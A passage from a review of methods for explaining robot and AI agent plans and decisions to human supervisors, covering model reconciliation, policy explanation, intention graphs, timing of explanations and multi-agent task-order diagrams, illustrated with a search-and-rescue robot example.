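*Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) studies when an agent that has a plan should explain it. The paper assumes that the robot and the person have different models of the task. The person may not know, for example, that a camera needs calibrating before it takes a picture, so the robot's detour to calibrate it looks pointless. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model. It is complete when no other plan is better than the robot's in the corrected model, so a reasonable person would not object to it. The shortest complete explanation contains the fewest corrections.

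Earlier methods delivered all the corrections to the person's model before the robot moved, but Zakershahrak and colleagues deliver them in parts as the plan unfolds. They compare the robot's plan with the one the person would expect, find the first action where the two differ, and give the corrections needed there. Then they repeat the comparison with the person's updated model until no differences remain.

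The difficulty is that the parts depend on one another. Say Robot 3 explains at step 2 that it is going round the back because of the gas, and mentions at step 6 that its battery is too weak for the stairs. The operator now wonders why it bothered with the detour at all. Zakershahrak and colleagues built three methods that treat this problem differently:

- The plan-prefix method requires everything so far to keep making sense, so no later correction may make an earlier action look wrong.
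- The next-action method requires only the coming action to make sense, on the assumption that a busy person doesn't look back.
- The any-prefix method accepts that several plans may be equally good. It stays silent as long as at least one of the plans the person could reasonably expect begins the way the robot's does.

They tested the methods on people recruited online, who supervised a simulated Mars rover and judged whether each of its 30 actions was questionable. The introduction deliberately left out that the rover had limited storage and memory and that its camera needed calibrating. Two of the 30 actions were random, and three spatial puzzles kept the participants busy. Each person received explanations in one of five ways:

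| Way of explaining | Accuracy of judgements | Actions questioned (2 were random) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole explanation at the start | 0.804 | 7.3 |
| Whole explanation split at random | 0.746 | 8.8 |
| Plan prefix | 0.858 | 5.3 |
| Next action | 0.852 | 5.3 |
| Any prefix | 0.872 | 4.9 |

The three new methods beat both baselines, and participants also reported less workload with them. The three did not differ significantly from one another. Zakershahrak and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the small size of the parts. That explanation doesn't fit the random split, which also delivered one correction at a time but did worst of all. It seems to matter more that each correction arrives when the person needs it.

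The sample has a bigger problem. The researchers recruited 150 people but kept only 94, excluding the rest as invalid because they failed to identify the random actions. This is a normal way to remove people who click through a survey without reading, but it also removes people who let a bad action pass. The study therefore shows that well-timed explanations reduce false alarms, but it provides very little evidence about overreliance. A supervisor who asks fewer questions could understand better or just be more relaxed.

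The method needs a good guess at what the person believes and a plan that won't have to change. In simulated rover problems of the same type, the plan-prefix method took between 9 and 55 seconds to compute on a laptop. That is fast enough for a mission planned in advance, but too slow for an unexpected gas reading.

### How much is too much

A longer explanation can tell the operator more, and it takes more effort to read. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give this trade-off a mathematical form. They borrow it from information theory, which measures information in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with evenly balanced odds. The aim is to choose the explanation that makes this quantity as large as possible:

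I(Y;Z) − β · I(X;Z)

X is the full detail of the situation, Z is the shortened description the person receives, and Y is what the person needs to work out from it. I(Y;Z) is the number of bits Z carries about Y, and I(X;Z) is the number it carries about X, called the description's complexity. β sets the penalty on complexity. When β is high, the best description is short and crude.

Suppose Robot 3 has eight equally likely reasons for stopping. The operator should leave it alone for four of them and drive it in for the other four. Naming the exact reason takes 3 bits, but only 1 of those bits affects the decision, so with a penalty of β per bit the message scores 1 − 3β. A message that says only "leave me" or "drive me" takes 1 bit and scores 1 − β. The short message scores higher whenever β is positive, and if β is above 1, sending nothing, which scores 0, is better than either.

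Sanneman and colleagues tested whether people behave as the formula implies, using a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and +1. Participants saw a heat map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. They used it to rank the rewards of different features and draw the best route across the grid, then rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. Some maps merged squares with similar rewards. Others were equally complex but merged squares in unhelpful ways, such as into vertical strips, and so lost more information about the rewards. The researchers measured this loss, called distortion, as the average squared error in predicting a square's reward from the map.

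In one version of the grid the rewards were random, and in the other they fell off steadily from a single best square. Higher distortion went with poorer understanding in both, with correlations of −0.83 and −0.97 for the rankings and −0.68 and −0.63 for the routes. Higher complexity went with more workload on the random grid, with a correlation of 0.53, but on the orderly grid the correlation was only 0.23 and not statistically significant. When the researchers analysed both grids together, the correlation was significant. A second experiment with colours in place of squares gave similar results for workload and rankings, but distortion no longer predicted how well people chose routes. Sanneman and colleagues suspect this was because the displays were harder to read.

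The link with understanding is expected, because people can't recover information that a map leaves out. The link with workload is more informative about people, but it is the weaker result. The participants also had no time limit and no robots to watch, so we don't know how large the effect would be at a busy console.

The formula also assumes that whoever shortens the message knows what the operator needs to conclude. Robot 3 has mistaken a shadow for a hole, so it would put the stop in the "leave me" group and drop as irrelevant the one fact that would have made the operator suspicious, which is that only one camera had detected the hole. Short messages are efficient when the agent is right, but it may be wrong, so there is a good case for including a sign of doubt even when the formula would drop it.

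### When an explanation is worth the delay

Sometimes it is best for a system to give no explanation. *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu et al., 2020) describes an explanation by its content, its effect on the operator and its cost, and has the system explain only when doing so improves the overall result. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-involved Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara et al., 2020) uses probabilistic model checking to decide when to explain. A program works through the possible courses of events in a model of the system, with their probabilities, and calculates how well each strategy would do.

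*Explainable Human-in-the-loop Dynamic Data-Driven Digital Twins* (2022) summarises an approach whose central assumption is that an explanation makes the person more likely to perform the task successfully but delays the action, because people need time to take in the explanation.

Some invented numbers for Robot 3 illustrate this. Suppose the right decision is worth 100 points if the operator makes it immediately, and 1 point less for every second of delay. Without an explanation, the operator decides in 5 seconds and is right 60% of the time. With one, the operator takes 17 seconds and is right 90% of the time.

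- Without the explanation the expected value is 0.6 × 95, or 57 points. With it the value is 0.9 × 83, or about 75, so Robot 3 should explain.
- If fire is spreading and every second costs 5 points, the values are 45 without the explanation and 13.5 with it. Robot 3 should keep quiet and let the operator act.
- If there is no fire but an experienced operator would be right 85% of the time anyway, the values are about 81 without and 75 with. Robot 3 should again keep quiet.

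So the same sentence about the same gas reading can be worth giving to a novice but not to an expert. This is a much better approach than assuming that more transparency is good, because the designer has to state what the explanation is supposed to improve and what its drawbacks are.

The model's weak point is that nobody has a reliable figure for how much a given sentence improves a given operator's odds, and the answer is sensitive to that figure. The simple version also assumes that explanations always help accuracy. An explanation that makes a wrong stop look reasonable takes time and lowers the chance of a right decision. A designer could add this effect to the model, along with the attention the operator takes away from the other three robots, but would need experiments to estimate the values.

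The same approach can cover warnings as well as reasons. In *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021) calculate when and in what form to notify people that a task is coming, so that they have time to recall its context. Their example is people and robots delivering goods together. At the rescue console, the notice might read "Robot 3 will need a decision in about a minute", which takes almost no time to read and lets the operator finish with Robot 1 first.

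### Letting the operator choose

If the designer can't know how much detail an operator needs, perhaps the operator should decide. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that tested this. Participants chose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission, with advice from software that was sometimes wrong. They worked with a fixed low level of transparency, a fixed high level, and a level they could choose themselves. The researchers also varied the stakes of the decision.

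When participants had the choice, they picked the higher level on 41% of missions, and more often on missions that seemed difficult to them. The stakes had no effect on which level they picked. Having the choice didn't make them more accurate at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

That last result is worrying. The formula for when to explain takes into account how serious a mistake would be, but participants went by how hard the decision felt. Operators are most likely to accept a wrong answer without checking when the case looks easy. An operator who is sure that Robot 3 is standing in front of a real hole won't open the panel that shows the 55%, even when the stakes are high.

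The studies are not a strong test of the idea, however, because the fixed high level didn't improve accuracy over the fixed low level either, although it did shorten decision times. If the extra information doesn't improve choices, it can't matter much who controls it. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these data with their earlier work on the same task, higher fixed transparency did improve accuracy, along with decision time, workload and trust. For now, a reasonable design would show the higher level by default and let the operator turn it down, at least where mistakes are serious.

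### A minute to spare

After giving a language-model agent an instruction, people have nothing to do for one or several minutes while it works. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of such agents for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent "looking at the wrong folder". But most found the trace nearly unreadable, and watching felt like a waste of time. Eleven said they switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Switching away makes supervision harder because the agent may finish, stall or need an answer at any moment.

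Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's own, in which another language model reads the agent's trace as it appears. Sidecar lists decisions the agent has made without being asked, such as how to calculate the number of dishes for a dinner party, with the evidence behind each. It also suggests directions the work could take. The user can ask Sidecar questions, but Sidecar cannot change the agent's work.

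Sidecar uses several of the timing rules discussed above. It offers more as the wait gets longer and as the agent produces more evidence, and nothing new while the user is typing to the agent. The designers first tried having a language model predict how long each wait would last, but the predictions were too inaccurate, so Sidecar uses the time already elapsed.

Sixteen people then made short videos or small web programs, once with Sidecar and once without. The median wait was 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 with it. Participants spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for scattered attention fell from 6 to 3, and the rating for progress made during the wait rose from 2 to 5. Mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5.

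Some of that demand came from paying the attention a supervisor should pay. Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still running, and one of them saw that it was building the wrong kind of game and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same person understood what the agent was doing only after seeing the finished screen. The rest of the demand came from working out what the suggestions meant and how they related to the agent's work. One participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead, but found that each new suggestion arrived while they were still following up the last. Sidecar showed a designer who couldn't program accurate remarks about an algorithm, but she wanted to know where the agent had got its spacing and fonts.

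The study didn't measure whether the videos and programs were any better, so its evidence is about attention and how people felt. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest. Many also said they looked at Sidecar more than at the code, which could become a problem because a supervisor who reads only the summary will miss whatever it leaves out.

Sidecar was built for a person who runs one agent and is idle while it works, but that way of working may already be becoming less common. Four of the participants described running several agents at once. They aren't idle while they wait for one agent, because another usually needs something from them, so they are in the same position as the operator with four robots. Pu and colleagues suggest that a later version could monitor all the agents and point to the run that most needs attention.

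## Producing explanations from one agent's plans and policy

A designer who has decided what the operator should see, and when, still needs a program to produce it. How that program works depends on what information it can get from the agent. If the agent uses a planner, the program can inspect the planner's model of the world. With a learned policy, the program may have only a record of what the agent did in each situation. If engineers have specified how the system should behave, the program can also use that specification.

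### Correcting the operator's model

Suppose Robot 3 has stopped because its scanner shows rubble behind the front door, and it now plans to drive round to the rear. The operator's map was made before the earthquake and shows a clear front door, so the detour looks pointless to the operator.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, introduced model reconciliation, the method of correcting the person's model that Zakershahrak and colleagues later adapted to deliver the corrections in parts. A model here lists the robot's possible actions, with the conditions, effects and cost of each, plus the starting situation and the goal. Say there are three ways into the building:

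| Route | Time to finish the search | Operator's model | Robot 3's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front door | 7 minutes | Clear | Blocked |
| Side door | 9 minutes | Jammed, passage wide enough | Free, passage too narrow |
| Rear door | 10 minutes | Clear | Clear |

The models also disagree about a fallen wall in the yard, which is on none of the routes. That makes four differences.

Every correction must agree with the robot's model. Let π be the robot's plan and M the operator's model after the corrections. The condition for a complete explanation, that no other plan is better, then becomes

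C(π, M) = C*(M)

where C(π, M) is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan there. The program searches for the smallest set of corrections that achieves this:

1. It starts with the operator's model and finds the best plan, which goes through the front door and takes 7 minutes. Robot 3's plan takes 10, so something needs explaining.
2. It tries each of the four corrections on its own and finds the best plan again. Freeing the side door, narrowing its passage or adding the fallen wall changes nothing, because the front door is still quickest. With the front door blocked, the best plan is Robot 3's.
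3. It stops there and reports that correction. If no single correction had worked, it would have gone on to pairs.

The operator therefore hears "The front door is blocked" and nothing about the yard. This explanation is short, but it can fail when the operator learns more. If the fire brigade now radios that it has freed the side door, the operator sees a 9-minute route and the detour looks wrong again. The operator had been mistaken about the side door in two ways, and the mistakes had cancelled out. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further true correction can undo it. The shortest monotonic explanation here is that the front door is blocked and the side passage is too narrow.

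Two other kinds of explanation need no search. One lists every difference between the models, which is complete but long. The other lists only the differences that concern actions in the plan. It is shorter, but it would leave out the front door, because Robot 3's plan doesn't use it. In a block-stacking test with ten differences, the shortest complete explanation needed two or three corrections, and the shortest monotonic one needed three to five. In a delivery problem with five differences, nearly all of them mattered.

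The corrections can also concern the robot's own abilities. For instance, the Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. A person who doesn't know this may skip these steps, and the robot may fall over.

A robot could instead avoid explanations by doing what the person expects. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) measured this trade-off in a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, using a mock search-and-rescue task with rubble on the map. The robot's best plans had an average plan cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction, and plans that the person would have chosen cost 16 and needed none. Robot 3 doesn't have this option because it can't drive through the rubble.

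The same paper tested whether people find such corrections natural. Students played the robot and explained plans by marking up a colleague's faulty map. Most of their explanations listed every difference, but when the researchers asked a second group to use as little information as possible, most gave the shortest complete explanation.

Another 27 people then played the commander. They earned 50 points for correctly judging whether a plan was the best available, and lost 20 for a wrong judgement and 5 for requesting an explanation. Most of those who requested one judged correctly. The researchers warned participants that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan, but never showed them one. The experiment suggests that people can use true corrections, but gives no evidence that they would notice a false one.

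Participants also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already the best on their own map. The scoring encouraged caution, but Chakraborti and colleagues point out that people don't plan perfectly either. This weakens the formula, which assumes that an operator with the right model will see that the plan is optimal.

A bigger assumption is that the program knows the operator's model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) mentions a variant that doesn't require this and instead finds explanations that work for several possible models at once. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) objects that giving a robot one's entire mental model would be too cumbersome, and uses a language model to infer how the person's model differs from the robot's, based on the person's question and the robot's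 data. A question like "Why don't you use the front door?" does reveal what the operator believes, but an operator who hasn't noticed the detour won't ask it.

For a supervisor, the worst weakness is that the method corrects only the operator's model. If the robot has mistaken a shadow for rubble, the search will produce the same short explanation and replace the operator's correct belief with a false one. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a person might dispute a correction and try to change the robot's model instead, but their algorithms don't handle such disputes.

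### Asking a learned policy when it acts

A robot that has learned by trial and error may have no list of conditions for its actions. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, describe a system that can tell an operator when such a robot takes a certain action, why it did something unexpected, or what it will do in a given situation. They demonstrated it on controllers with hand-written conditional logic, simple learned controllers that store values in a table, and neural networks.

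The input is a set of runs, recorded or simulated, and a list of features that are either true or false. Suppose the designer chose three features for Robot 3 at the door, and the runs gave this picture:

| Gas above limit | Smoke inside | Robot 2 present | Robot 3's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Enters |
| No | No | Yes | Enters |
| No | Yes | No | Halts |
| No | Yes | Yes | Enters |
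| Yes | No | No | Halts |
| Yes | No | Yes | Halts |
| Yes | Yes | No | Halts |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Halts |

The operator asks, "When do you halt at the door?" A literal answer would list five situations with three conditions each. The program shortens it by merging situations that have the same action and differ in only one feature, because that feature evidently doesn't affect the action there.

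All four rows with gas end in a halt, so they merge into "gas above limit". The remaining halt, in the third row, matches the seventh row in everything except gas. Those two merge into "smoke inside and Robot 2 absent". The minimal formula is

gas OR (smoke AND NOT Robot 2)

The program then fills in a sentence: "I halt at the door when gas is above the limit, or when there is smoke inside and Robot 2 isn't here." To explain a particular halt, it reports whichever part of the formula is true at that moment. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the method to several agents and uses the standard Quine–McCluskey algorithm for the merging.

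The answer depends on which situations are in the record. Suppose Robot 2 was never at the door in any run with smoke, so the fourth and eighth rows are missing. If the program may fill these gaps however makes the formula shortest, it will report that Robot 3 halts when there is gas or smoke. That answer omits Robot 2, so the operator won't learn that sending it to the door would let the search resume.

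*Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) notes that a policy usually leaves some combinations undefined, for example because the system can never reach them. Filling those gaps is harmless, but the table of runs alone doesn't show whether a missing combination is impossible or just unrecorded. The paper's definition of a policy also allows several actions in one situation, so the rows no longer divide cleanly into halts and entries.

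The choice of features also limits what an explanation can tell the operator. The feature "hole ahead" would be true both of a real hole and of a shadow that the software mistook for one, so a formula that uses it can't help the operator tell them apart. A program can choose the features automatically, but as Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, it may then divide situations at arbitrary thresholds that mean little to a person.

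### Explanations by purpose

The formula for halting does not include the robot's goal. An operator who hears that Robot 3 halts for gas may still wonder whether it is trying another way in or has given up on the building. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that people usually explain behaviour by its purpose, whereas answers like those above cover only the next action. Their intention-aware policy graph adds purposes to the same kind of record.

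The graph has a node for each combination of features that occurred in the runs. Each arrow represents an action and the situation it led to, and is labelled with how often this happened. A person then proposes desires that the agent might have. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) defines a desire as performing a certain action in a certain kind of situation, such as entering at an open door. The agent's intention towards that desire is the probability that, from its current situation, it will reach that kind of situation and perform the action there. To calculate this, the program multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in the desired action, then adds the results.

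For example, in 100 recorded halts at a blocked front door, Robot 3 drove to the rear door 80 times and went back to base 20 times. The rear door was open on 60 of those 80 visits, and the robot went in each time. When it halts, its intention to enter is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 × 1, or 0.6. Choosing to drive round raises this to 0.75, so the program can answer "Why are you driving round the building?" with "Because it makes it more likely that I get in".

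Montese describes a ladder of questions, on which each level gives the causes of the level below. For Robot 3 it could look like this:

- Actions: "Why did you turn left?" To reach the rear door.
- Intentions: "Why are you going to the rear door?" To enter the building and search it.
- Desires: "Why are you searching when your battery is low?" Because finding survivors has priority over returning to base.

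The graph answers questions about actions and intentions. Montese's group has applied it to real driving data, where it can explain that a car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid a collision, and can flag bad behaviour such as ignoring stop signs. Work on questions about priorities is still in progress. Existing methods assume that an agent pursues one goal at a time, or the most probable of several, but a car that brakes during a lane change may be giving up one intention to pursue another.

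Montese also points out that an intention of 0.03 could mean either that Robot 3 isn't trying to get in or that it is trying but has almost no chance. She therefore calculates a second figure, the potential intention, which is the highest value the robot could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. If the potential is 0.7, Robot 3 has abandoned a building that it could still enter, and the operator may want to send it back. If the potential is also 0.03, the operator needs another robot.

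Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues let the user set how high the number must be to count as an intention. At a threshold of 0.5, the halted robot counts as intending to enter, although it failed to do so after 40 of the 100 halts. At 0.9, the program avoids this mistake but cannot answer when the operator asks what Robot 3 wants to do now. A higher threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more of the agent's behavior unexplained.

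The method doesn't need access to the agent's code or the rewards it learned from, so it suits an agent bought from another company. But a person has to guess the agent's desires. If nobody thinks of "stay within radio range", the graph will link the resulting behaviour to another desire or to none. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest inspecting the situations in which the agent seems to have no intention and proposing new desires for them. Montese leaves open whether any such method can give reliable explanations when a language model is part of the agent.

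### A model kept for explaining

Engineers who build a robot often know its reasons for halting without having to infer them from its runs. Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose storing this knowledge in a separate explanation model that runs alongside the system. Their framework, MAB-EX, adapts a loop that IBM devised for software that adjusts itself. It has four phases:

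1. *Monitor.* The program records sensor readings and the controller's commands, and possibly what the operator does.
2. *Analyse.* It decides whether anything needs explaining, either because the operator has asked or because something unusual has happened, such as a series of contradictory commands.
3. *Build.* It finds possible causes in the explanation model, which connects events with the system's reactions.
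4. *Explain.* It turns the result into words or pictures for a particular recipient, using a second model of what that person prefers and understands.

The simplest explanation model is a tree of causes. For Robot 3, the root would be "halts", with branches for gas, waiting and a hole in the ground. Each branch has a condition for the program to check and a sentence that a person wrote in advance. Sentences further down the tree are more detailed. Researchers have built such trees for operators of autonomous underwater vehicles and, according to Blumreiter and colleagues, found that the trees improved the operators' mental models.

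A tree is easy to add to an existing robot because the program only has to read the robot's variables. But meeting a branch's condition shows only that a cause is plausible. When two branches fit, the tree can't determine which cause made the robot stop.

Blumreiter and colleagues also sketch a more elaborate version, in which the model consists of executable rules. Their example is a car waiting at roadworks although the road ahead seems clear. One rule forbids the car to enter while vehicles are coming the other way, another forbids it when an emergency vehicle has registered to pass, and each has a written reason attached. The program can run the rules forward to answer a question such as "When can we go?" It can also use them to control the traffic. In that case, the explanation comes from the rule that produced the behaviour, as in MYCIN.

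To reduce the manual writing this requires, Schwammberger and Klös start from timed automata, diagrams of a system's states in which each transition has a condition, an action and possibly a time limit. They pair each action with its conditions and treat the conditions as the reasons for the action. To explain the current state, the program traces the recorded events back through the diagram. In their example, a car's priority increases as it waits, and it may turn at a junction only if its path is clear and it has the highest priority. If someone asked "Why aren't we moving?", the program would trace the delay to another car's higher priority.

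The engineers then remove what a given recipient doesn't need. For example, someone investigating why a delivery robot keeps braking doesn't need its reasons for turning left. Experts add facts that the diagram lacks, and the model can keep adapting to its user during operation. Schwammberger and Klös had not implemented the process when they published it. Beyer and colleagues mention a later extension of MAB-EX in which a digital twin, a simulated copy of the system, serves as the explanation module.

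### Answering while the mission runs

All of these methods could produce an answer for the rescue operator, but they differ in how much must exist before the robots leave and in how they cope with surprises:

| | Preparation | Work during the mission | Something new happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reconciliation | The robot's model and an estimate of the operator's | Search for the fewest corrections | Works once the robot has updated its own model |
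| Policy queries | Features and recorded or simulated runs | Compare the current features with the formula | No evidence until new runs include it |
| Intention-aware policy graphs | The same, plus a list of possible desires | Look up the intentions for the current situation | No evidence until new runs include it |
| Tree of causes | Causes, conditions and sentences | Check the conditions | No answer until someone adds a branch |
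| Executable rules | Rules with reasons attached | Trace events back or simulate ahead | Works only if the rules cover it |

Policy queries and intention graphs can be quick during the mission because most of the calculation can take place beforehand. The running time of the Quine–McCluskey algorithm grows exponentially with the number of features; three binary features give 8 combinations to sort, but 20 give more than a million. Designers can reduce delays by computing the formulas for common questions in advance and keeping the list of features short.

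The difficulty with explanation models is that they may not cover everything an agent does. Blumreiter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that makes an emergency manoeuvre in freak weather. If the model doesn't contain that behaviour, the car can't explain it at the time. A learning component or a human expert can add the explanation later for use in similar situations.

Model reconciliation handles surprises best, since a newly blocked door is the sort of difference it looks for, and it needs no recorded runs. It is slow because the program has to solve a planning problem for every set of corrections it tries. In tests by Chakraborti and colleagues on a 12-core computer, explaining block-stacking plans took 2 to 19 seconds when the models differed in three places, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten. Their approximate version was hardly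 faster in two of the three test domains. It was clearly faster in the third, but in two of the four problems there it found only three of the five corrections needed.

Delivering the corrections in parts doesn't avoid the delay, because even the fast version of Zakershahrak and colleagues' plan-prefix method must compute all the parts before the robot sets off.

The timings suggest keeping the differences few. If the operator's display has shown each important map change as it happened, Robot 3's information may differ from the operator's in only one or two ways when the robot finds the rubble, and a search over so few differences could finish while the robot is still turning round.

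## Explaining what several agents decide together

If the operator's map is up to date, Robot 3 can explain its detour in one sentence. But an operator also has questions about several robots at once, such as what else will be late if Robot 3 stays where it is. The answers depend on team-level reasoning, meaning the decisions about who does what, with whom and in what order. The operator can misunderstand these decisions even if every robot explains itself correctly.

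Suppose that three of the robots share four tasks at a collapsed house:

- Robot 1 clears the path (A), then helps to lift a fallen beam (C).
- Robot 2 helps to lift the beam (C), then helps to carry out an injured man (D).
- Robot 3 searches the garage (B), then helps to carry out the man (D).

Robots 1 and 2 lift the beam together, and Robots 2 and 3 carry the man together.

The path is clear before the man comes out, but no robot's record shows this order. To work it out, someone has to notice that the beam at the end of Robot 1's record is the same one at the start of Robot 2's. Robot 2's record is also misleading on its own. Its first entry is lifting the beam, so an operator who read only that record would expect the beam to be up within minutes, but Robot 2 will stand beside it until Robot 1 has finished clearing the path.

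### One policy for the whole team

Kayla Boggess, Sarit Kraus and Lu Feng have written three papers on this problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Their 2022 paper, *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assumes a centralised policy, a single rule that chooses each agent's action based on the situation of all the agents.

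The program describes each joint situation by true-or-false features, such as whether the drone has detected the victim, and counts how often each joint action led from one situation to another. For a drone and two ground robots with three tasks, this gave 63 situations and 577 transitions. That is far too much to read, so the program finds the most probable route from the start to the completion of all tasks. It gives a transition with probability p the length −log p and runs Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest path. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path is the most probable one.

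The operator gets a chart showing which agents complete which task at each stage. In the example, the drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, then the two ground robots remove an obstacle, and then the drone fights a fire. The chart doesn't show how probable this sequence is. If the team has many ways to do the job, even the most probable sequence may occur in only a small share of missions.

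The program also answers questions, using the method that Hayes and Shah developed for single robots. The method worked badly when applied directly to a team. When asked when the drone rescues the victim, the program listed conditions about a ground robot not detecting the fire or the obstacle. It left out that the drone can't do the rescue without a ground robot, which is what an operator would need to know. Boggess and her co-authors fixed this with a filter that keeps only the robots, features and actions that matter to the task. With four search-and-rescue robots, the filtered program took 31 milliseconds, while the unfiltered one was still running after an hour. But the program doesn't discover this kind of cooperation itself, so a person has to give the filter the rule that a rescue takes a drone and a ground robot.

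In a survey of 116 people, participants answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with animations of the same route. They got 5.2 of 6 right with the filtered answers and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. However, they rated the charts significantly higher than the animations only for completeness, and rated the animations at least as high for helping them understand the team, which is a good reason not to rely on ratings to measure understanding.

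### Asking for a different order

An operator who sees the team's plan may want another one. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, handle questions such as "Why don't Robots 1 and 2 remove the obstacle before Robot 2 fights the fire?" The operator names only the tasks that matter, and the rest can happen at any time. The program translates the requested order into a formula:

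P<sub>>0</sub>[◇(obstacle by 1 and 2 ∧ ◇(fire by 2))]

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and P<sub>>0</sub> means "with a probability above zero". So the formula is true if there is some chance that Robots 1 and 2 remove the obstacle and that Robot 2 fights the fire later on. The program then works as follows:

1. It searches the recorded situations and transitions for a path that satisfies the formula. If it finds one, the team can follow the requested order.
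2. If it finds none, the records may just be too thin. The program simulates more runs, starting from the situations that already match most of the request, and searches again.
3. If there is still no such path, it finds the first task that fails and reports what distinguishes the situations in which the team completes that task.
4. It corrects the request at that point, changing as little as possible, and looks for the next failure.

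Suppose the operator wants Robots 1 and 2 to remove the obstacle, then Robot 1 to rescue the victim, and then Robots 2 and 3 to fight the fire. The program first reports that the robots have to fight the fire before they remove the obstacle. It moves the firefighting to the start of the plan, then finds that Robot 1 needs Robot 3's help to rescue the victim. The plan works with both corrections.

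With five search-and-rescue robots and five tasks, checking a feasible request took 24 seconds, and explaining a request with three faults took 90 seconds. This is too slow when a robot has just stopped at a door, but it would be fine for planning the next half-hour.

In these explanations, "cannot" means that the program found no recorded or simulated run in which the trained team did the thing in question. The robots may still be able to remove the obstacle first if the operator steers them by hand.

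Boggess and colleagues tested the explanations on 88 people. Each participant saw the team's plan, an alternative that wouldn't work and an explanation of why, and then judged whether a third plan would work. On average, they answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly, compared with 0.6 with a baseline that was adapted from a single-agent method and explained only the first fault. Guessing among the three possible answers ("yes", "no" and "not sure") would have given about 1.3.

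The printed example helps explain the low score. The alternative plan has two faults, but the baseline explains only one, that the fire must come before the obstacle. Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that participants couldn't answer the question about the third plan correctly without also knowing that Robot 1 needs Robot 3's help with the victim. This is a useful warning about incomplete explanations, but it also means the baseline was easy to beat.

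### Merging the records of robots that decide alone

Robots at a disaster site often can't share everything they see. Under a decentralised policy, each robot follows its own rule and acts on what it observes nearby, and the robots share no common clock. The program that explains their decisions therefore has no record of the robots' joint situations to search, only a separate sequence of completed tasks for each robot. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) merges these sequences into a Hasse diagram, a graph that shows which tasks must come before others.

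Each node in the graph is a task, labelled with the robots that did it. The method assumes that robots finish a joint task at the same moment, so it can use joint tasks to line up the robots' records. The program begins with an empty start node and reads one robot's task sequence at a time. For each task, it adds a node if the task is new, or adds the robot to the label if the task is already in the graph. It then draws an arrow to the task from the robot's previous task, or from the start node if this is the robot's first task.

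For the three robots at the collapsed house, this gives:

| Sequence | Nodes | Arrows added |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1: A, C | New: A (Robot 1), C (Robot 1) | start → A, A → C |
| Robot 2: C, D | Robot 2 joins C. New: D (Robot 2) | start → C, C → D |
| Robot 3: B, D | New: B (Robot 3). Robot 3 joins D | start → B, B → D |

The last step is transitive reduction, which removes every arrow that a longer route makes redundant. The arrow from the start to C goes, because the route through A already leads there. The other five stay, and they form two routes:

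- start → A → C → D
- start → B → D

In the graph, C comes after A, which corrects the misleading impression from Robot 2's record. The graph also shows that A precedes D, which was not in any robot's record, and that B and C have no known order. If Robot 3 gets stuck in the garage, the operator can see that the beam can go up on time and that only carrying out the man will be late. For this purpose, the graph has to come from simulated runs, because a record of the live mission contains only the tasks the robots have already finished.

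Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct and complete. It is correct if no path shows a robot's tasks out of order. It is complete if every robot's whole sequence of tasks lies on at least one path. In the example, the first path contains everything Robots 1 and 2 did, and the second contains everything Robot 3 did.

Every arrow runs from an earlier event to a later one, so no path can reverse the order of a robot's tasks. The program adds an arrow for each consecutive pair of tasks and removes one only if another path connects the same two tasks, so no robot's sequence is lost.

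The proof covers a single recorded mission. If Robot 1 did A before C yesterday and C before A today, merging both days would create a loop, and the graph would no longer give any order. A robot that recharges twice in one mission would also create a loop unless the designer numbers the repeats. A diagram records only who did what and in what order, so it can be correct and complete without giving any reasons for those actions.

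### "Must" and "may"

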